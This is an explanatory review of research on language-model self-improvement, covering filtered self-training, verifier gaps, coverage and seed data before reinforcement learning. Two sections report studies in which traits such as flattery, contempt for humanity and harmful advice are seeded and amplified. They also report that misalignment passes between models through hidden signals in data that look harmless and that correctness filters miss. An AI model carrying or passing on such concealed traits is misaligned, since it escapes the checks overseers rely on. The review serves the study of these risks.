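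A habit can spread even if it is only slightly associated with correct answers. If attempts with the habit pass 50% of the time and the others 40%, the habit's odds of appearing rise by a quarter each round. A habit found in 60% of attempts would appear in 65% of the accepted traces after one round and 82% after five, assuming that each new model reproduces its training data exactly. This can happen even if the habit doesn't cause the correct answers, because it may be more common on easy problems, which supply most of the traces.

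Lucky reasoning is harder to filter out when guesses can easily pass the verifier. On a four-option question, suppose 20% of attempts reason soundly and the rest guess. A quarter of the guesses pass, so half of the accepted traces are lucky. If each new model copies the mixture it was trained on, sound reasoning makes up 80% of the accepted traces in the next round and 94% in the one after, so repeated filtering removes most of the lucky traces. But when the model can't solve a question by reasoning, every accepted trace is a guess, and a weaker seed leaves more of these questions.

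In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find the shortest path through a maze, then had them label harder mazes and train on the results. Filtering out paths with an illegal move worked much better than checking only that a path ended in the right place. A path can reach the right end point by jumping between places that aren't connected, much as a written solution can reach the right answer through a false step.

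### The generation-verification gap

Another round can help only if the accepted outputs are better than the model's outputs in general. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the *generation-verification gap*:

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f)$$

Here $f$ is the model that writes the answers, $g$ is the model that checks them, and $\hat u_g$ is the score $g$ gives each answer. The function $w$ turns scores into weights, in the simplest case 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard", and $J$ is average accuracy. The gap is therefore the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all answers, measured before any retraining.

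For a single problem with pass rate $p$, suppose the checker accepts correct answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. Then

$$\text{gap}=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}-p$$

If the model is right half the time ($p=0.5$) and the checker accepts 80% of correct answers ($a=0.8$) and 40% of wrong ones ($b=0.4$), two-thirds of the kept answers are correct, so the gap between their accuracy and the model's is about 17 percentage points. If the checker accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, the gap is zero. With a reliable answer key, $a=1$ and $b=0$, so the gap is $1-p$, provided the model produces at least one correct answer.

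The *relative gap* divides the gap on each problem by the room left for improvement. In the example, the model could have improved by 50 points, so the relative gap is 33%. This makes comparisons between strong and weak models fairer, since a model that is already 99% accurate can't have a gap above one point.

A positive gap alone doesn't guarantee improvement. The attempts must vary in quality, the check must tell good from bad, and retraining must closely reproduce the distribution of selected answers. If retraining loses at most $\varepsilon$ of the selected answers' accuracy, the new model's accuracy rises by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$. A seed can therefore harm later rounds by narrowing the range of attempts, even if it raises accuracy at the start.

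Song and colleagues measured the gap in pretrained-only models that checked their own answers without an answer key. On mathematics, the gap was zero or negative for Qwen-1.5-0.5B, Qwen-2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B under nearly every checking method, although these models solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the relative gap rose with pretraining compute, provided the prompt asked for reasoning before the score.

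The gap also depended heavily on the task. On Natural Questions it stayed below one point for every Qwen-2 model from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, probably because recognising a correct fact takes about the same knowledge as recalling it. On small sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2-72B solved 8.8% of the grids and had a gap of 17 points, while the smaller Qwen-2 models had almost no gap. So a seed that teaches a model to write out its reasoning may do little for self-improvement on factual questions if the model has to judge its own answers.

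When Song and colleagues ran repeated rounds on GSM8K, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds for models from 7B to 72B. Pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$, so the models became more reliable on some problems while losing rare correct answers to others. These losses would also matter in a loop with an answer key, because the hardest problems enter the data only through rare correct answers.

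In the first round, the 7B and 14B models improved by more than their measured gaps. The excess came from learning to put the answer in the required format, not from better reasoning. A seed step can teach that format earlier, so a model with a good seed may show a smaller first-round gain than an unseeded one.

### The coverage condition

The gap describes how much selection would help, but not how many attempts it would take to produce a response worth selecting. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) study this number in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They develop the "sharpening" view of self-improvement, in which the model scores its own responses. In their main theory, the score is the response's log-probability, so the target for a prompt $x$ is the model's single most likely response, $y^*(x)$. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely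 of all possible responses is hard.

The *coverage coefficient* measures how rarely the original model $\pi$ produces its target:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

The fraction is the average number of samples needed to draw the target once, so a lower coefficient means better coverage. The coefficient averages this number over prompts, so the prompts that need the most samples affect it most. If half the prompts need two samples and the other half need 1,000, the coefficient is 501.

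Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any method that only samples from the original model and reads off probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}$. They also give a guarantee for a simple method that samples many responses to each prompt, keeps the most likely one and fine-tunes on it. Up to a constant, the share of prompts on which the new model falls short of probability $1-\delta$ for the target is at most

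$$\frac{1}{\delta}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\rho)}{n}+\frac{C_{\text{cov}}}{N^*}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts, $N^*$ is the number of samples per prompt apart from a logarithmic factor, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce, and $\rho$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Adding prompts shrinks only the first term. The second shrinks only with more samples per prompt or better coverage, so a developer can't make up for a seeded model's poor coverage by collecting more problems of the same kind.

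The theorems don't directly cover a loop with an answer key, because the most likely response may be wrong. The natural counterpart there is the average of $1/p$, the expected number of attempts per correct answer. For the two hypothetical models with 95% and 90% accuracy per step, this average is 3.5 and 24, respectively. A 15-point difference in accuracy becomes a nearly sevenfold difference in average attempts.

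The guarantee also assumes that fine-tuning can reproduce the distribution of selected responses, which may be unrealistic for a small model. Huang and colleagues show that giving difficult prompts more of the samples reduces the total number needed, and that RL with deliberate exploration can avoid the dependence on coverage if the problem has enough structure.

Wu and colleagues observed that models with high accuracy after the initial fine-tuning on labelled data tended to benefit more from later rounds with DPO than from SFT alone, while models with low accuracy gained little from DPO. They suggest that the deciding factor is coverage, meaning how much of the space of correct answers the fine-tuned model already reaches. If so, a developer comparing seeds should measure pass@k on the training problems, with $k$ set to the number of attempts planned for each round.

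### Is there a minimum starting accuracy?

Two experiments suggest that self-improvement needs a minimum starting accuracy, but the minimums they found are very different. Lee and colleagues found a threshold of 98%. They trained ten copies of a 14-million-parameter model, each with different random settings, on sums of up to 10 digits, written with the last digit first. Each copy then labelled between 10,000 and one million 11-digit sums and trained on its own labels, which were not checked for errors.

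For the copies that started below 98% accuracy on 11-digit sums, more self-generated data meant lower accuracy on both 11-digit and 12-digit sums. For those above 98%, the amount of data had no clear effect. Every run used the same total number of 11-digit training examples, so larger sets were repeated less. A model with 97% accuracy would make about 300 different mistakes in 10,000 labels and 30,000 in a million. Training on many different mistakes seems to have been worse than training repeatedly on a few.

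Lee and colleagues divided their ten models at 98%, and they didn't test whether another cut-off would fit better. The figure also applies to unfiltered labels. In multiplication, they kept only the answers on which at least four of five separately trained models agreed, which raised the accuracy of the labels for 5-by-6-digit problems from 31% to 93.3%. With the help of such filters, models that had started with 5-digit numbers eventually multiplied 9-digit numbers almost perfectly, even though their unfiltered labels were at first far less than 98% accurate.

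Errors were more harmful in earlier rounds. Lee and colleagues added artificial mistakes to the training data at round 5 or round 20, then continued for five more rounds. The model tolerated more mistakes when they were added at round 20. Realistic mistakes, such as a dropped or off-by-one digit, did more harm than random numbers. The models also failed to correct their earlier mistakes. Their accuracy on sums they had mislabelled fell as training continued, although they could still go on to solve longer sums. These results are a reason to filter most strictly in the first rounds, which are closest to the seed.

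The other threshold is roughly 30% accuracy on puzzles in which some people always tell the truth and others always lie. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) infer that a model needs to reach this level before its judgements of its own answers provide more signal than noise. They had Gemma 3 models answer each puzzle and then judge their own answers several times. Answers with enough votes for "correct" or "incorrect" became the positive and negative examples for DPO. After one round, the 4B model had improved from 31.0% to 40.7%, but the 1B model had improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%.

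That figure comes from a few models of different sizes, so size and starting accuracy changed together. To test the threshold properly, researchers would need to seed one model to several levels of accuracy. The formula for the gap also does not imply an accuracy threshold, since the gap is positive at any pass rate between 0 and 1 as long as the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Weak models may fail because they also judge answers poorly, or because retraining loses more accuracy than a small gap can add.

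The 4B model's later rounds support this emphasis on judgement. The table gives its accuracy with different sources of labels.

| Training of Gemma 3 4B | All puzzles (%) | Puzzles with 6–8 people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 10.3 |
| One round, own judgements | 40.7 | 17.5 |
| Two rounds, own judgements | 43.3 | 20.3 |
| Three rounds, own judgements | 44.1 | 19.7 |
| One round, true answers | 46.6 | 21.4 |
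| One round with own judgements, then one with true answers | 53.2 | 30.2 |

The results for the second and third rounds come from the best of several voting rules, so even those small gains may be overstated. A single round with true answers did better than three rounds of self-judgement. Using true answers after one self-judged round added 12.5 points, so the model could still learn, and the quality of its labels was limiting its improvement.

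### Keeping the amount of data fixed

Later rounds often train on more data than earlier ones, which makes it hard to tell whether the traces have improved or there are just more of them. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of data the same in every round. Each round, the current model made ten attempts at every training problem, and they kept at most one correct solution per problem. They then continued training that model on a fixed number of these solutions (2,000 for GSM8K), discarding all the data from the previous round.

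| Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.9 | 76.0 |
| After round 1 | 52.5 | 83.0 |
| After round 2 | 56.0 | 83.0 |
| After round 3 | 56.9 | 83.2 |
| After round 4 | 57.6 | 83.2 |

Two-thirds of the gain in pass@1 came in the first round. The test had 500 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, so the improvement after round 2 could be due to chance. The scoring also required an exact format, so some of the first-round gain may have come from the model learning that format.

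From round 1 to round 4, the number of questions the model could solve within 20 attempts rose from 415 to 416. The later rounds made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve in some attempts, but added almost no new ones.

Costello and colleagues also compared sources of data for a single round of fine-tuning on 2,000 examples. Gemma-2-2B did almost as well with its own correct solutions (52.5%) as with correct solutions from the larger Gemma-2-9B (54.0%). It scored 45.5% with the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K and 45.1% with its own solutions when they weren't checked for correctness.

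The ranking was different for pass@20. The model trained on 6,000 human-written solutions scored only 44.0% on one attempt but 85.6% on twenty, the highest pass@20 in the comparison. Despite its low single-attempt score, such a model might supply correct solutions to more problems for the next round. However, its lead over the model trained on self-written data could be due to chance, and Costello and colleagues did not run further rounds from the human-written version.

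### Gains that disappear on other tests

A model can become more accurate on the task it is trained on while getting worse at others. In *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three models generate solutions to GSM8K problems, removed the solutions with wrong answers and fine-tuned the models on the rest. They tested the models on GSM8K and two other sets of mathematics problems. The table shows changes in percentage points.

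| Model | GSM8K | SAT Math | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +9.3 | −18.8 | −11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | +5.3 | −15.6 | −9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | −4.5 | −25.0 | −4.1 |

These drops may exaggerate the loss of reasoning ability. The SAT changes are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests the test had only 32 questions, so a drop of 18.8 points would be six questions. MAWPS consists of elementary word problems, and another training run raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's score on it from 12.8% to 62.9%. Much of a change that large on easy problems probably comes from the format of the answers. Still, scores on both outside tests moved in the same direction for all three models, and Wu and colleagues likewise found that out-of-distribution performance and the variety of solutions fell while pass@1 rose.

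Yuan, Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to memorisation. They estimated that a model's early and late layers contribute most to solving mathematics problems. Self-training changed the middle layers most, whereas Alibaba's training of a model on 700 billion tokens of mathematics changed the early and late layers most. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the two kinds of training used very different amounts and types of data.

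Their remedy is to merge the self-trained model with the original after every round by averaging their parameters. In one run with Llama-2-7B, self-training had lowered scores on three outside tests by 21 to 25 points. Merging brought all three back to at least their original level and left the GSM8K score 20.5 points above where it started. In a loop that begins with a seed step, merging with the original model would presumably also dilute what the model learned from the seed, whether useful or harmful.

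### Do seeded traits grow?

A correctness filter does not remove unrelated traits, so a trait in the seed could build up over many rounds. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this with seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism, contempt for humanity and a tendency to give harmful advice. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They fine-tuned a model on a small seed set that displayed the trait, had it answer new prompts, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, and repeated the process. Another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

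With SFT, traits mostly faded or stayed level. A mystical, effusive tone held steady when each cycle used at least several hundred examples, and with a large enough seed set it lasted at least 20 cycles. Each cycle therefore copied the tone very closely. If each had preserved only 90% of it, about 12% would be left after 20 cycles.

Traits rarely grew over repeated cycles, and growth was hard to reproduce. Superstitious optimism grew in one setting with 24 seed examples, but with 26 it almost vanished by the sixth cycle. When Roe and colleagues repeated the 24-example run ten times from the same seeded model, the trait never grew again. In a related experiment, in which pretrained models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, amplification occurred in 12 of 270 trials. Models that amplified a trait under SFT usually became less coherent, and one eventually wrote little except lucky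 emojis.

Preference training produced different results. Roe and colleagues ran repeated rounds of DPO, always treating the latest model's response as preferred and the original model's as rejected. When each round continued from the last checkpoint, traits grew across a wide range of settings and the text often remained fairly coherent. When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

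In that experiment, every pair rewarded the model for moving further from the original. DPO on correct and incorrect attempts applies that pressure only if the trait is more common in the correct ones. Even so, restarting from the original model, as STaR and ReST-EM do, looks like a useful precaution against unwanted traits as well as overfitting. The experiments used small datasets, 12 test questions per trait and no correctness filter, so they are only indirect evidence about reasoning loops.

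### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A trait can also pass from teacher to student through data that doesn't visibly contain it. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. General misalignment spread the same way through data that looked harmless. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in 2026. A correctness filter would not catch such a signal, since the data can be entirely correct.

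Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. A simplified version of their theory shows why a shared origin could matter. Suppose both start with parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher then changes by a small amount $\Delta$, which includes the trait. For any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. Training the student to match the teacher, with squared error as the loss, moves its parameters in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

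$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

To a first approximation, a training step can't move the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. Training on numbers can therefore give the student the teacher's preference for owls. If the student starts from different parameters, $\Delta$ no longer describes the difference between the two models, and the argument no longer holds.

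Filtered self-training meets the condition in every round, because the model that writes the attempts and the model that trains on them descend from the same original. This is true even when each round restarts training from that original. Restarting may stop a trait from building up, but it doesn't block this route of transmission. Self-distilled seed data meets the condition from the start, while seed data from a teacher in another model family would seem safer in this respect.

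Later work has weakened that reassurance. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between pretrained models that did not share their initial parameters, training data, size or architecture. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, full fine-tuning on seed data may pass on less of this hidden signal. The paper also notes that the student only sometimes inherits the trait.

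Most of the evidence concerns simple traits, and Nature Asia notes that it is unclear how more complex ones would spread, so it is unknown whether a reasoning habit such as giving up early can be passed on this way. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often also become more likely to show traits related to the teacher's, so a developer who tests a seeded model only for its teacher's known quirks could miss some of the traits it picked up.

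## Reinforcement learning after the seed step

RL can undo much of the damage from a bad seed if the seeded model still solves some problems and the reward covers whatever the seed damaged. In one test of 361 seed sets, a small model recovered almost fully even when every seed example contained an error. But a seed can also limit RL. In several experiments, the seeded model that scored best before RL did not score best afterwards, and sometimes RL did better with no seed.

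### How RL changes what the seed taught

Unlike Zhong and colleagues' filtered self-training, which mixes the seed data back in every round, RL never trains on the seed examples again. It also learns from failed attempts. Only GRPO's optional penalty for drifting from the starting model directly pulls the model back towards the seed.

Take again a habit that appears in a share $s$ of attempts, with a success rate of $a$ with the habit and $b$ without it. The overall pass rate is $P=sa+(1-s)b$. If a raw score $z$ controls how often the habit appears, the simplest form of RL changes that score in proportion to

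$$\frac{dP}{dz}=s(1-s)(a-b)$$

RL weakens a habit that causes failures and doesn't change one that has no effect on the reward. It also has little effect on a habit that appears in almost every attempt or almost none. The signal for a habit found in 99.9% of attempts is about 250 times weaker than for one found in half of them, because there are so few attempts without it to compare.

A correctness filter changes the habit's share in the same direction, by this amount divided by $P$, but RL repeats the change far more often. If a bad habit appears in 90% of attempts and halves the pass rate, three rounds of filtered self-training would reduce it only to 53%, even if each new model copied its data perfectly. The seed data mixed into each round would bring some of it back. An RL run makes hundreds or thousands of smaller updates, each based on fresh attempts.

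To learn from a group of attempts, GRPO also needs the group to include both successes and failures. With a pass rate of $p$ and $G$ attempts, the chance of getting both is $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$. For eight attempts, this chance is 57% at a pass rate of 10%, 8% at 1% and 0.8% at 0.1%. A seeded model that rarely succeeds can therefore still improve, but slowly.

### Recovery from corrupted seed data

In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested how much damage GRPO can repair. They used OLMo-2-1B, a model that had only been pretrained, and word problems from GSM8K. To make the errors realistic, they collected 601 wrong answers from a trial run of GRPO and identified six common types, such as arithmetic mistakes, wrong operators and forgotten steps. A program then inserted these errors into correct solutions and recalculated the later steps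 to match.

The experiment used 361 seed sets, including one uncorrupted set for comparison. The others varied in the type of error, its position (first or last equation), the share of examples affected (10% to 100%), and whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong. Each seeded model then trained with GRPO on ordinary GSM8K problems until its performance stopped improving.

After the seed step, average pass@2 accuracy was 43.61% with correct examples and 13.80% when every example was corrupted. After GRPO, the average was about 60% at every level of corruption. Pass@2 scores are higher than ordinary accuracy.

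After GRPO, even the worst model trained on a corrupted seed scored only 1.83 points below the one trained on the correct seed, although some seeds had reduced accuracy almost to zero, with a low of 0.04%. The seed behind that low score probably taught correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer, the combination that did the most harm on average. If so, the model could still reason and had to relearn only how to give the final answer. The long run also helped, because 40,000 steps at eight attempts each give 320,000 attempts, and even a pass rate of 0.02% would produce about 64 successes to learn from.

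Misra and colleagues then removed nearly all the reasoning from the seed. Each of their *format-only* traces contained just one sum in the required layout. In the incorrect version, the answer was a random number, as in "655 + 115 = 26".

| Seed data | Pass@2 after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00 |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71 |
| Worst of the corrupted GSM8K sets | 58.88 |
| 8 correct format-only traces | 60.93 |
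| 8 incorrect format-only traces | 69.30 |
| Best set of correct format-only traces | 69.82 |

GRPO scored higher with any of the seeds than without one. Part of this gap came from formatting, because the grader accepted only answers in an exact format and GRPO without a seed produced badly formatted traces. When the model had 32 attempts per problem, GRPO alone reached 80.1%, and seeds added less than 10 percentage points.

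At other set sizes, correct format-only traces did as well as those with wrong sums, so the low result for eight correct traces may be an unlucky run. The 69.30% therefore doesn't mean that wrong sums are better than right ones.

More surprisingly, seeding with a few trivial sums worked better than seeding with thousands of correct solutions to problems like those in the test. Misra and colleagues suggest that the GSM8K seed tied the model to one style of solution and so limited its exploration during RL. But the GSM8K seed also involved far more training. Four passes in batches of four give eight updates for the eight traces and 6,913 for the 6,913 GSM8K solutions. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the seed's content from the effect of the extra training.

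Across all the seeds, accuracy before GRPO had almost no correlation with accuracy after it (between −0.06 and 0.00, depending on the number of attempts). This was partly to be expected, since the final scores of the GSM8K seeds hardly varied. The standard error on a 1,319-question test is about 1.3 points, so there was little real variation to predict. The correlation is therefore poor evidence about cases where final scores differ widely.

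RL also narrowed the gap between seeded models in *PRIOR* (2026), which trained models to use tools on images. Three seeded models scored 59.34%, 47.43% and 43.45% on 6,431 questions before RL, and 67.67%, 67.66% and 66.24% afterwards. A gap remained on CharXiv, the hardest of the five tests, where they finished at 40.80%, 35.10% and 31.40%, in the same order as before RL.

### Teaching habits of reasoning

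Format alone is not always enough. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model usually has no direct way to find the answer, so it has to try combinations and abandon those that fail.

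"Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners" (Gandhi et al., 2025) compares Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B over 250 steps of PPO, an older RL algorithm that GRPO simplifies. The task was Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before RL, Qwen already made more use of four habits: checking results, backtracking from failed approaches, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

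To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown traces with chosen combinations of them, then fine-tuned both Llama and Qwen on these traces before RL, which they call priming. After priming with traces that included backtracking, Llama improved during RL about as much as Qwen. When the seed contained all four habits, RL strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two, as one would expect if only checking and backtracking helped to win the game.

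Traces with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones if they showed the right habits. Traces of the same length filled with placeholder tokens did not help, and left Llama at about 30–35% after RL. Empty traces did not help either, and they harmed Qwen, which stopped using the habits it already had.

Differences in the tasks and seeds could explain why empty traces failed on Countdown but format-only traces succeeded on GSM8K. A model can solve most grade-school problems by doing a few steps in order, whereas Countdown requires a search. OLMo-2-1B could already solve about 22% of GSM8K problems on a single attempt. Each format-only trace also contained an equation and left a place for reasoning, while an empty trace teaches the model to skip reasoning.

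A model can also learn the habits from text other than examples of the task. After training on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text selected for containing the four habits, Llama improved during RL about as much as Qwen, while a version trained on similar text without the habits improved little. All the RL results are for one game and two 3B models, so the most useful habits may differ in other tasks.

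### DeepSeek-R1's cold start

The best-known seed step before RL, used for DeepSeek-R1, taught the model both format and habits. DeepSeek had first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes switched languages. For DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of long traces before RL. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes this "cold start" as a way to avoid instability early in RL.

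According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team sampled several traces per problem from R1-Zero and used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to clean up the format and translate the reasoning into the question's language. They preferred traces that began by working out what the problem required and then included reflection and verification. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) adds that human annotators corrected traces from R1-Zero, but says the exact composition of the seed set is unknown.

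Much of the seed thus came from a version of the original model that had already been through RL. The best seed in Chen and colleagues' experiment with images had a similar origin. The model had learned the reasoning skill during RL, and training on the seed passed it on in a more readable form. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek kept the set small to avoid fixing the style of reasoning before the model could develop its own during RL. The model apparently still switched languages after training on the seed, because the next stage of RL added a reward for staying in one language.

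R1-Zero's success shows that a very large model can learn to reason by RL without any seed data. It is weaker evidence that small models can do the same, since the same team's early runs with 7B and 16B models made little progress.

### What the original model must already contain

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes between knowing the individual skills that a solution needs and sometimes producing a complete solution. In the paper's experiment, RL worked reliably only when the model could already sometimes produce a complete solution.

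The task used two operations on five-digit strings. The first moves the first digit to the end, and the second adds three to the first digit, wrapping around after 9. In that order, they turn 41527 into 15274 and then 45274. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both kinds. Qu seeded three small models with one or both operations and, in some cases, with 100 or 300 worked examples that combined them. Every seeded model then received the same 150 GRPO updates, repeated three times. The table gives average accuracy in percent before and after RL.

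| Seed data | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| First operation, 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| First operation, 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| Both operations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations, 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| Both operations, 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

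The models seeded with both operations could perform each one almost perfectly, but the two Qwen models never combined them successfully and learned nothing from RL. Adding 100 examples that combined the operations was enough for them to learn from RL. Gemma seems to be an exception, but before RL it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, according to its logs. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts. A test score of zero therefore doesn't prove that a model has no successes for RL to reinforce.

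Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) report a different result in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*. They invented biographies and asked Qwen2.5-1.5B questions that combined facts learned in training with new facts in the prompt. One seed dataset taught the model to recall learned facts and to use facts from the prompt as separate skills. Two others used 10% or 20% of the available combined questions. All three seeded models started with similar accuracy on combined questions. After the same RL on 12,800 such questions, accuracy had nearly doubled for the model taught the skills separately and had barely improved for the other two.

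This is unusually direct evidence that seeds with the same starting accuracy can lead to different gains. The separate-skills seed had about 90,000 examples, while the other two had roughly 18,000 and 36,000. But it still led to better results when Cheng and colleagues matched the number of examples and the number of reasoning steps.

Here the individual skills were enough, whereas in Qu's experiment they usually weren't. This is probably because Cheng and colleagues' model could already answer 24% to 35% of the combined questions before RL, depending on how unfamiliar the questions were. It therefore had complete successes to learn from, unlike the two Qwen models in the string task.

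### When a high SFT score misleads

Developers usually start RL from the seeded model with the highest accuracy. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues tested this practice in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. They seeded Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base with traces from strong reasoning models, then ran GRPO and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics tests.

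Too many passes over the same data raised the score after SFT but not the score after RL. Mistral's SFT score kept rising for four passes, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. Qwen3's score after RL fell with more SFT, although the seeded models still scored far above the original. In one comparison on MATH500, Llama trained on varied examples scored 5 points lower before RL than Llama trained repeatedly on fewer examples, but 5.94 points higher after RL. Still, for the same amount of SFT computation, two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

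Training on the shortest traces raised the SFT score faster than training on a random selection, but usually led to lower scores after RL. Kang and colleagues suggest that short traces are close to what the model already writes, so they are easy to learn but prepare it poorly for harder reasoning.

How a model learns from a fixed seed set can matter as much as which examples are in it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, used correct traces from Qwen3-8B and varied only the loss. One loss excluded tokens to which the model assigned low probability. On logic puzzles, it gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base its best score before RL but led to its worst score afterwards.

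Their own method, PEAR, gives a token less weight if the student is unlikely to write what follows it in the trace. Before limits on extreme values, the weight on token $t$ is

$$G_t=\gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{p_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If the teacher would write the rest of the trace with probability 0.72 and the student with probability 0.072, the weight is about 0.1. The idea is that the student would rarely continue that way during RL, so there is little point in teaching it to start. The table shows accuracy in percent after GRPO on a second collection of puzzles.

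| Original model | GRPO alone | Ordinary SFT, then GRPO | PEAR, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 2.8 | 8.4 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.8 | 13.1 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8.0 | 49.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 15.0 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

The seed helped every model, but the 1.7B model finished 25 points higher when it learned from the traces with PEAR than without it. A small model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason scored only 36% on MATH500 after ordinary SFT and GRPO, compared with 72% after PEAR and GRPO. RL evidently didn't make up for the harm that ordinary SFT had done to this model.

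### Predicting the result of RL

Kang and colleagues propose two measurements that predict the final score better than SFT accuracy does. One is *held-out loss*, the SFT loss on examples kept out of training. It can rise while accuracy improves, because it penalises a model for becoming too certain of its preferred way of solving a problem. Suppose a held-out trace takes a valid step by using a token to which the model gives a 20% probability. That token adds 1.6 to the loss. If further training reduces its probability to 1%, the token adds 4.6, and the model will also try that step far less often during RL.

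The other measurement is pass@k with a large $k$, in this case 64. GRPO mostly makes a model more reliable on problems that it can already solve occasionally, and pass@64 gives much more credit for occasional successes than ordinary accuracy does. From $n$ attempts with $c$ correct, the standard estimate for one problem is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A model that gets 4 of 256 attempts right has an accuracy of 1.6% on the problem but a pass@64 of 69%.

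The table shows how well each measurement ranked the seeded models by their score after RL. A rank correlation of 1 means the ranking was perfect.

| What varied in the seed step | Student | SFT accuracy | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
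| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

SFT accuracy was useful, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8, but using it to choose among a few close candidates could easily lead to the wrong model. Held-out loss has no entries in the last two rows because it can't fairly compare different seed sets. Each set has its own held-out examples, and some text is harder to predict. Pass@64 is therefore more useful than held-out loss for choosing between teachers.

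Pass@64 also predicted the final score itself better than SFT accuracy did. When the choice of examples varied, pass@64 explained 92% of the variation in Llama's final scores, while SFT accuracy explained 58%. For Mistral, the figures were 98% and 73%. To make such predictions, a developer first has to run RL on a few seeded models and fit a line to the results.

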